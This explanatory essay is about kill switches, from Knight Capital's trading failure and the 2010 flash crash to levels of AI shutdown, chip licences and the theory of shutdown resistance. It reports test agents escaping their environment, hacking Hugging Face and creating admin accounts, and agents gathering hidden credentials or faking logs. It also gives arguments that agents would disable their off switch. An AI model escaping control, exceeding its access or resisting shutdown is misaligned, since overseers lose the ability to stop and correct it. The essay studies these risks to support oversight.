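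Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg too.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy later. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

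Knight controlled the servers, no enemy was jamming its commands, and the software would not have resisted a shutdown. The delay came from people having to notice the problem and decide to act, much as it did with the Patriot crews. The staff also tried to repair the fault, as engineers naturally do, but a diagnosis can take any amount of time and isn't needed to stop the system.

### What a faster stop would have saved

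If the loss grew at a constant rate, each minute cost

$460 million ÷ 45 ≈ $10.2 million

A halt after five minutes would then have cost about $51 million, and Knight would have avoided nearly nine tenths of the loss.

The true saving would probably have been larger, because the mistaken repair spread the fault from one server to eight. If Knight removed the new code after 20 minutes and each server lost the same amount per minute, the first 20 minutes account for 20 server-minutes of loss and the remaining 25 minutes for 200 (25 × 8). Each server-minute would then represent a loss of about $2.1 million, and a halt after five minutes would have limited the total to about $10 million. The 20-minute figure is invented, and the added servers may not all have been equally busy, but an early stop saves more when losses accelerate.

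An automatic limit could have blocked the orders much sooner. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the shares accumulated. On average the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so SMARS would have passed the limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. It did have automatic shutdowns elsewhere, for some of one trading group's strategies.

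According to the SEC, Knight had an earlier chance to fix this. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's staff could have ended their crisis by disconnecting one firm, but the "flash crash" of 2010, which gave the flash war argument its name, had no such switch. The crash was investigated by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* is the official record of the inquiry, and the two agencies' staffs published their main findings on 30 September 2010.

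Share prices were already falling that day on worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The inquiry did not name the seller, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that the company was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas.

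The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although there were few real buyers. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

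At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange run by CME Group stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The safeguard detects when the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one.

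Buyers returned during the pause. Duffy (2010), then CME's chairman, told the Senate that the contract reopened at 1056.75 and rose nearly 4% to 1097 within three minutes. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with starting the recovery in share prices too.

CME was judging its own safeguard. The market also recovered less fully than its price did. According to the FIA's account of a CFTC staff presentation, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting in the market stayed much lower than before. A large new sale might have started another fall.

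The pause applied only to futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Many trading firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved sharply, so that people could check for errors. These off switches worked, but when many firms used them at once, the market lost buyers it needed. The only bids left for some sell orders were placeholders of a penny, which firms had posted to meet a formal duty to quote a price and never expected to honour. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

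Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m. Stopping the original seller at 2:45 would have removed one source of selling pressure but would not have brought back the buyers who had left. No firm could order the others to resume buying, and none would have wanted to be the only buyer in a collapsing market.

### Stops for a single firm

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, before Knight's failure. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach the market and block any that are clearly mistaken or duplicated, or that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

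Knight Capital's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the SEC's market access rule. They had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS, the firm's automated order router, malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

Unlike the market access rule, the European Union's rules mention a kill switch. Since January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm has needed a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one program without stopping them all. Compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality or be in constant contact with someone who does.

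Other parts of the European rules would have helped Knight more. Alerts about trading problems must appear within five seconds. Firms must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat, and when a strategy reaches the limit, the system must shut down until a designated person turns it back on. This limit would have replaced the counter that Knight moved in 2005.

American futures rules are looser. In 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed rules for automated trading that included kill switches, but it withdrew them in 2020 in favour of general principles that leave the details to exchanges. The large exchanges have their own switches. At CME, for example, the clearing firm that guarantees a trader's deals can cancel all of that trader's waiting orders and block new ones. Exchanges also offer to cancel a firm's orders automatically if its connection drops, which follows the halt-by-default principle.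 European exchanges must be able to cancel a member's orders when the member asks or after the exchange suspends the member.

A switch at the exchange is a good backup because it doesn't depend on the software that has failed. A clearing firm can also lose its own money if its customer goes bankrupt, so it has less reason to wait and hope. But an exchange sees only the orders on its own market. Knight's trades went to several exchanges, so none of them could see its whole position.

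Newer controls limited the damage from a trader's mistake at Citigroup in London in May 2022. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that was supposed to sell gradually over the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024, partly because no control rejected the whole order and because the trader could dismiss a list of warnings without reading all of it.

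About 0.3% of the mistaken order went through, mainly because of the automatic block and the slow pace of selling, which gave the trader time to cancel. Even so, the $1.4 billion in sales briefly pushed down several European markets.

### Stops for a whole market

The United States already had market-wide trading halts in 2010, but the flash crash that year did not trigger them. The first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which was down about 9% at its lowest. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because under the rules of the time that threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

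Regulators first added a halt for individual shares. Under the rules CNNMoney described in 2010, a share that moved 10% in five minutes stopped trading for five minutes. A stricter system called limit up-limit down began replacing these halts in 2013, when new market-wide thresholds also took effect.

| What sets off the halt | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| A large company's share price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, usually 5% above or below its average over the past five minutes | That share | 5 minutes |
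| The S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, before 3:25 p.m. | All US-listed shares | 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 13%, before 3:25 p.m. | All US-listed shares | 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 20%, at any time | All US-listed shares | The rest of the day |

Smaller companies' shares usually have a 10% band. Trades cannot take place outside the band, so the penny trades of 2010 should not recur. The band works like the tractor's virtual fence, except that it moves with the average price, so a share that falls slowly can lose 20% in an afternoon without a halt.

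These limits are a poor substitute for stopping a faulty firm from trading. In 75 of the 154 stocks Knight traded, its trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves above 5%. In many of the others, it could have kept losing money without coming near a limit.

### Whether halts calm a market

A pause gives buyers time to find out whether a fall has a reason. It can also frighten investors into selling earlier. Suppose trading stops when an index falls 5%, and it is already down 4.5%. An investor who needs cash today may sell now, before the halt makes that impossible. If enough investors think the same way, their sales cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

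China's stock market in January 2016 looks like a clear case of the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt stops them. New rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after the main index fell 5% and for the rest of the day after it fell 7%. On 4 January, the first day the rules were in force, the index fell 5% and trading paused. About seven minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7%. On 7 January, this second fall took about two minutes. The regulator suspended the rules that night and blamed the magnet effect.

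The thresholds were unusually close together, though. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would lock investors in for the day. Investors also had other reasons to sell, including worries about the currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

The American thresholds are further apart. They were severely tested in March 2020, when selling during the pandemic triggered the 7% halt on four days. An industry working group, which included the exchanges that ran the halts, concluded that they had calmed trading as intended. The halts did not end the selling, since the market closed below the 7% level on three of those days. But it never reached the 13% threshold, which is some evidence against a strong magnet effect. Nobody knows what would have happened without the halts.

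Halting trading in one share or fund can distort the prices of others. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in about 470 shares and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They could not do this reliably while exchanges kept pausing trading in the funds or their holdings, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

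The best length for a pause depends on why prices are falling. An official advisory committee thought the five-second pause worked well in 2010 but warned that it could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. That seems right, because five seconds is a long time for a computer that has run out of buyers but too short for a person to read about a bank failure and decide what it means for their pension fund.

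Short pauses seem useful when prices fall because orders have temporarily disappeared. They help much less when investors have good reason to sell, and they can do harm when the next threshold is close.

### AI agents as traders

Most trading programs follow rules that people wrote or fitted to past data, but central banks are now preparing for AI agents that devise and carry out their own strategies. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that such agents might learn that they profit from market stress and act to make it more likely.

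The risk from autonomous AI trading is still mostly in the future. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Human traders expect the change to take longer, though they have an interest in believing so. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, they told St. Clair (2026) that the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would protect their jobs for a while.

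The Bank of England worries most that many AI trading agents will do the same thing at once. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that committee member Jonathan Hall also thinks agents could collude or threaten the supply of buyers and sellers. The committee returned to the subject in its November assessment and looked at agents in different institutions that respond to similar information, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026).

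If twenty firms build their trading agents on the same AI model, a flaw in the model could make all twenty sell together, which would be a common-cause failure. Each firm could have a perfect kill switch and still be unable to prevent a crash. If their switches also had similar triggers, the firms might all stop trading together, as many did in 2010.

Regulators are still studying herding by AI agents. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is simulating this behavior. The Bank rejects a parliamentary committee's charge that it has taken a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden says the Bank is running experiments with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. This work may also examine whether markets need new circuit breakers or kill switches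 to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She thinks it is unrealistic to expect a person to oversee every action an agent takes.

A kill switch for AI trading alone would be hard to target. European firms must already record which algorithm is responsible for an order, but these records do not show whether dozens of differently named algorithms depend on the same model. Halting the whole market is simpler, but it also stops trading that does not involve AI.

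In the United States the discussion is at an earlier stage. *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agenda for a CFTC forum on 28 October included whether and how the agency's rules should apply to trades by autonomous agents. The answer should be easy for an ordinary broker, because the market access rule covers orders regardless of what produced them. A firm that lets an agent trade shares therefore still needs limits that the agent cannot exceed.

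### What remains after the stop

An individual trading firm can usually stop its programs more reliably than an army can stop a drone, because the firm owns the servers and the exchange can also cut off its trading. Exchanges can also undo some of the harm afterwards by cancelling trades. Knight Capital failed because it had not prepared to use the control it had.

The thousands of programs trading in a market have no single operator, so someone outside the firms that run them has to set the conditions for a halt in advance and have authority over all the firms. Stock exchanges and their regulators have that authority within their own country. Trading in currencies and cryptocurrencies is spread across many countries and venues, and nobody can halt all of it.

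A trading firm may still be at risk after a successful stop. A kill switch cancels orders that are still waiting, but the firm keeps what it has already bought and still owes what it has sold short. Suppose a firm buys $100 million of shares and plans to sell futures immediately to protect itself against a fall in price. If the switch acts between the two steps and the shares then fall 3%, the firm loses $3 million.

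The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a concern among members of the forum, which advises the Bank on AI, that a kill switch might unintentionally disrupt critical functions. A controlled halt is often better than an abrupt shutdown of the whole system. The firm blocks new risks at once but keeps a separate, simpler system, or a person with a telephone, to reduce the positions it already has.

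After Knight's orders stopped, exchanges cancelled its trades in only six stocks, those with the most extreme price moves, and Knight had to close out the positions from the rest. The loss left it with less capital than regulators require, and it merged with a competitor within a year.

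## Switching off computing services and the AI that runs on them

Knight Capital's engineers could reach the servers they needed to stop. Other computing failures have been harder to control because staff lost access to the system, nobody owned it, or there were too many copies of it.

### Facebook, the DAO and WannaCry

During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers issued a command that accidentally disconnected the company's data centres from the rest of the world. A tool that audits such commands should have blocked it but had a bug. Johnny Young, a former IBM cybersecurity expert, told Communications of the ACM that it was alarming for one tool to be a single point of failure.

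An automatic safeguard then made the problem worse. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, withdrew from the internet whenever they lost contact with the data centres. Halting by default makes sense when one server loses its link, but all of them lost contact at once, causing a false stop of the whole company. According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Reveals The Cause Of Its 6-hour Outage* (2021), the outage lasted so long because it also disabled the tools that staff needed to investigate and repair it. The backup network for remote access failed too, so engineers had to travel to the data centres and get through their physical security.

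Anyone who operates an off switch therefore needs a separate way into the system, to confirm that it has stopped and to restart it. A company that lets AI agents run its network would be in Facebook's position if it had to switch those agents off.

The DAO was an investment fund that existed only as a program on Ethereum, a network of thousands of computers that all run the same programs and keep the same records. Investors had put in about $150 million of ether, Ethereum's currency. On 17 June 2016, someone exploited a flaw in the program and began moving money out, eventually taking about $50 million. Many people watched it happen, but the program had no off switch and no single owner controlled the computers.

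The program's rules kept the thief from spending the money for about four weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate what to do. On 20 July, most of the network's operators adopted a modified version of Ethereum that moved the money to where investors could reclaim it. A minority objected to rewriting the records and kept the old version running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. Reversing one program's actions took 33 days and permanently split the network, largely because nobody had settled in advance who had the authority to stop the program.

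WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. On 12 May 2017, it began encrypting files and demanding ransoms, and it reached more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. That afternoon a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address for about $11, hoping to track the infections. He did not yet know that each new copy of the worm checked the address and shut down if it got an answer.

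Hutchins greatly slowed the worm by registering the address it checked, but this did nothing for files it had already encrypted. It also failed wherever a firewall blocked the address, because the worm kept running if it got no reply. Attackers later tried to revive the worm by flooding the address with traffic. Within days, other people had released versions that checked a different address or none at all. Hutchins could stop so many copies only because the worm's author had built the same check into all of them. Anyone planning to stop a piece of software should expect copies, including some without the switch.

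### From the user's account to the power supply

All three lessons apply to AI. The table lists seven levels, from narrowest to broadest, and builds on those that Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish in their work for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The times are rough estimates, measured from when someone with authority decides to act.

| Level | Who holds the switch | How fast it acts | What else it stops | How to confirm the halt |
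|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The company selling access to the model | Seconds to minutes | The customer's other work on that account | New requests from the account fail |
| Agent software | The organisation running the agent, or its software supplier | Seconds to minutes | Tasks the agent had half finished | The program has ended and its passwords no longer work |
| Model service | The developer or a cloud company | Minutes | Every customer's use of the model | Test requests fail at every site |
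| Network | Cloud companies and internet providers | Minutes for one address, hours or more for many | Other services on the same connections | Traffic stops, though the program may still be running |
| Chips | The data centre's operator or a cloud company | Minutes, if someone knows which chips | Other work on those chips | Their power use drops |
| Data centre | Its operator | Minutes to hours | Every tenant in the building | Staff on site check the machines and meters |
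| Power | The electricity company or grid operator | Minutes to cut the grid supply, possibly days to stop the machines | Every tenant, and perhaps the neighbours | The backup generators have stopped too |

To cut off only certain users, an operator must be able to identify them accurately. A provider can block the account of a customer who misuses a commercial model, but the customer may open another account. In June 2026, Anthropic closed two models to everyone after a US order to cut off foreign nationals, because it could not check nationalities at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

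Companies already sell switches for agent software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. It also blocks the credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that the agent needs. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the product can only block credentials it has a record of. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, note that agents in tests have obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

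Switching off a whole model service avoids that problem but affects far more people. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages, for example, would need staff who could take over. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that a kill switch for AI is a collection of measures that can stop, isolate or "safely degrade" a system. A service could refuse new tasks and let supervised ones finish, much as the trading firm blocks new orders but keeps a way to close its positions.

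Cutting the network isolates an agent but does not necessarily stop it. If the model runs on the same machine as the agent, the agent can keep working there and may resume outside contact when the connection returns. Many private companies may control the routes into a data centre, and a single missed route leaves the agent connected.

Cutting grid power to a data centre would not stop its machines quickly, because data centres have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators that can often run for a day or more. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power, and call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". Someone would also have to shut down the generators. In practice that would be the operator, who could switch off the machines without involving the electricity company.

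Confirming the halt may be hard at any level if the agent has tampered with the records. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm whose agent breaks into several hundred organisations over several weeks while sending the firm false logs. Readings from a power meter that the agent cannot reach would be better evidence than its logs. A server with eight AI chips can draw around 10 kilowatts when busy and far less when idle. But a low reading shows only that the chips are idle, which would also happen if the agent had moved elsewhere.

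If operators start with the narrowest switch and each attempt takes half an hour to carry out and check, working through all seven levels takes three and a half hours. Where harm is spreading quickly, it would be better to start with a broader stop and restore innocent users afterwards. Companies may be reluctant to do that. Vermeer, the RAND researcher, told Hall that companies have an incentive not to use a kill switch, even where one is easy to build, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors.

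The levels also do not fail independently. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons the upper ones might all fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the agent has compromised the developer's systems, or nobody can agree quickly enough that there is an emergency. A capable agent could bring about all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, which would make this a common-cause failure.

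### A model that only its developer runs

An off switch is most effective when a model runs only on servers that its developer controls. Agents built on the model may be working for thousands of customers, but each has to send a request to those servers before it can choose its next action. If the developer stops the servers from responding, the agents can no longer make decisions. The developer can do this without finding the customers' computers or asking anyone's permission.

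To switch off a model, its developer has to know where all the copies are. A large company may run a model in several data centres, rent it out through cloud companies, and keep experimental versions for its researchers. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down everything using one family of internal models. On 29 July it shut down another version, which had been handling little traffic, according to OpenAI's technical report. A stolen copy would probably be even harder to find than one on the company's own machines.

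The operator also has to notice the problem, because even a switch that works within seconds does nothing about an attack nobody has seen. Anthropic uses AI to watch for sabotage by its models and alert staff. Axios reports that in a test of this monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, 20 went undetected in all ten trials and only eight were caught every time. The test accompanied a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer among the company's newest models.

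### An agent inside other people's systems

An agent that has entered other organisations' systems is harder to stop. The developer can still switch off the model but may not know what the agent is doing, and those organisations may not know whose agent it is. The agent may also have left behind programs and accounts that work without the model.

This happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI would score the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its technical report, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

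| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's staff to agents misusing an internal system. Staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. |
| 5 July | After the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI took the system offline and paused a number of tests. |
| 7 July | OpenAI approved a restart. |
| 8 July | Agents found a new way to reach the internet. |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
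| 12 July | Most of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked out the rest. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that unidentified AI agents had attacked it. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led it to begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. |

Hugging Face took about two days to detect the intruders and lock them out. The attack began on a Saturday, which probably slowed the response. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents were responsible, and by then the attack had been over for a week.

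METR thinks that some outside process stopped most of the agents on 12 July, because so many stopped together and they had not been discussing any approaching limit on their budgets, but it could not establish what the process was. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to stop the attack, so this does not count as a successful use of an off switch.

The lockout on 13 July was deliberate, but it protected only Hugging Face. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's network until 19 July. Stopping the first agents was not enough, because that day agents running on a different model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal system. When OpenAI did respond, its staff had to end the tests and remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

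The June alert was the best early opportunity to pause the tests, since people had noticed the agents and traced the activity to the right test. But a pause then might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI paused tests on 5 July and restarted them two days later. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not understand how significant this was. Unlike Knight's staff, who looked for the cause before stopping their system, OpenAI stopped its tests first, but it restarted them before it understood the cause.

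OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to The Next Web (2026). This rule would probably have stopped the June test, because the staff had found that the alert was real. OpenAI wants to eventually make shutdowns for severe problems fully automatic. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, Axios reports, though it designed that monitoring knowing what had happened.

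Thirty minutes seems reasonable for an attack like this one. OpenAI's technical report says the agents took just under 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to broad control of several groups of the company's machines. Thirty minutes would be much too long for other agents, since Knight lost an average of more than $300 million per half hour during its failure.

### An open-weight model with many copies

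An off switch is weakest for an open-weight model, because the developer can shut down only its own service. Other people control the remaining copies, and someone has to find them all and persuade them to stop. If 500 organisations run the model and 99% agree to stop, five will still be running it.

Stopping every copy of a model matters most if the model itself is dangerous, for instance because it is good at helping people make weapons. If only one agent built on the model misbehaves, stopping that agent is enough, and the other copies can keep running. But the agent may be hard to find. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one.

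A model that could copy itself would be harder still. Suppose that each day responders shut down a share s of the copies and each surviving copy then makes c new ones. From one day to the next,

copies tomorrow = copies today × (1 − s) × (1 + c)

If an AI has 1,000 copies, responders stop 80% of them each day, and each survivor then makes two more, the number falls to 600 after one day and 360 after two, and reaches zero in about two weeks. If each survivor makes five more instead, the number grows by 20% a day. The best open-weight models need several expensive chips, which limits how fast they could copy themselves. But Colgan and colleagues concede that switching off its computers is unlikely to stop an agent that can move before anyone detects it and orders the shutdown.

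Open weights also have advantages in an emergency. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own machines. This gave it an independent fallback, which Facebook had lacked, and that fallback depended on a model that no outsider could switch off.

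The three situations differ mainly in how many people have to act and how much they know. A developer that serves its own model can shut it down alone. To stop an agent in other people's systems, the developer and the victims have to realize they are dealing with the same incident. With open weights, responders may need hundreds of owners to cooperate, including some they cannot identify and some who may refuse.

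### Chips that need permission to run

Every copy of a model needs a chip to run on, and few companies make the most advanced chips. Some researchers have therefore proposed building the switch into the chip. In 2024, CNAS suggested an "operating license" without which an AI chip would not work, Axios reports. The licence would expire, like the tractor's permit, and a regulator would have to keep renewing it. Before the chip did any work, a protected part of it would check that the licence had a valid digital signature and had not expired.

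HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar plan in which a chip might also disable itself if someone tampered with it. Another approach limits how chips communicate. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) explains that a chip could connect only to a preauthorised set of others, or only below a maximum speed. A buyer could then use a few chips together but not assemble thousands into a supercomputer. The think tank opposes kill switches but considers this version much less controversial. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes both chip kill switches and connection limits in its list of controls that authorities could apply at data centres.

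How long the licence should last depends on its purpose. A 30-day licence would be good enough against smuggling, because a chip that reached a banned buyer would soon become useless. It would be a poor off switch in an emergency, because the average chip would run for another 15 days after the regulator stopped renewing licences. Nitzberg's one-minute signal would stop chips quickly but would also stop them by mistake more often.

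The switch would also attract attackers, who could block or forge renewals just as they could the tractor's permits, but this could disrupt a whole country's AI services. HotHardware also warns that repressive governments could shut down projects they disliked. Foreign customers might refuse to buy chips that Washington could disable. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in August 2025 that its products had no kill switches and should not have them, after China questioned it about possible hidden controls.

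Even a secure design would take years to have much effect, because the chips already in use would not have it. CNAS (2024) says that American officials cannot reliably tell who holds AI chips after export, so a regulator might not know which licences to refuse. It also expects the hardware needed for a given dangerous capability to shrink as chips and algorithms improve, so older or unlicensed chips would eventually be enough for some dangerous models. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree that every such chip should carry the mechanism. Chip licences could still be useful for large data centres full of new chips, where the most capable models run.

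### Extreme measures

If an AI system had spread around the world and nobody could stop it locally, governments might consider much more destructive options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that a government could in principle carry out quickly and alone: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. According to *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025), none is reliable and all could do enormous damage.

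A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a huge area. In July 1962, an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites. The effect on a modern data centre would depend on its shielding and its distance from the explosion, so hospitals, water pumps and telephones might fail while some well-protected data centres kept running. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

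The internet has no central switch. It consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks, which can often route traffic around a break. Even a successful shutdown would leave an AI system running on any machine that already held a copy. It would also cut off the people trying to coordinate the response, as the Facebook outage did on a smaller scale.

Using AI to hunt down other AI would cause less immediate damage, but the hunting AI would have to spread through other people's computers, and its owners might lose control of it too. A modest precedent is Welchia, a worm released in 2003 that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed the security update that would keep Blaster out. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps.

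Governments would also need to identify the attacker. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior US officials found that they had to establish who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. A government that mistook another country's hackers for a rogue AI could black out a continent without stopping the attack. Vermeer told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

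## Why an AI agent might avoid being switched off

Most failed stops so far happened because people noticed too late, hesitated or could not reach the machine. A stop can also fail because the machine resists it. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Researchers have since argued over whether a capable machine would let people switch it off.

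### The argument from goals

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to file as many reports as it can by evening, up to 100. The agent estimates a 20% chance that someone will switch it off at midday, when it has filed 50. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to file (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 50) = 90 reports. If it disables the switch, which takes as long as filing two reports, it can expect to file 98. An agent that picks whichever action yields the most reports will disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death or wish to live.

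In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot to argue that an AI agent might avoid being switched off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

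In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the general idea instrumental convergence. Some things, including survival, are useful for so many different goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people, for example, feel no urge to file their tax returns, but they do it because not filing would get in the way of other things they want.

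The agent filing reports has a reason to resist shutdown even though no one programmed it to preserve itself, which some critics say would be necessary. But the argument applies only if the agent knows about the switch and can interfere with it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system that almost certainly doesn't know people can shut it down and could not stop them if it did. The agent's goal must also extend beyond the moment of shutdown. An agent whose only goal is to finish the current sentence has little reason to resist being shut down in an hour.

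Bostrom points out that software able to copy itself may not need to protect any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. Such an agent might accept a switch that stops one copy but resist one that stops them all. It would also have a reason to resist changes to its goals. Halting an agent to retrain it therefore threatens its present goals in two ways, because the halt interrupts its pursuit of them and the retraining could change them.

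It is also unclear how many goals "most goals" covers. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to work out what rational agents would do if their desires were picked at random. It finds that rationality would still bias their choices, for instance towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. But a bias is weaker than a settled policy of staying on, and developers do not pick goals at random. The argument shows that many goals give a capable agent some reason to avoid shutdown, but not how strong that reason is compared with the agent's other reasons.

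### The off-switch game

One possible remedy is to make the agent unsure of what people want. In a simple model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot wants to do whatever is best for a human and is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it does not know. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once without giving the human a say, which is worth U.
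- It can propose the action and wait. If the human lets it go ahead, the result is worth U. If the human switches it off, the result is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the human knows what U is and makes no mistakes. The human will allow the action if U is positive and press the switch if U is negative, so waiting gives the robot whichever is larger, U or 0. Writing E for the average over everything the robot thinks possible,

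E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

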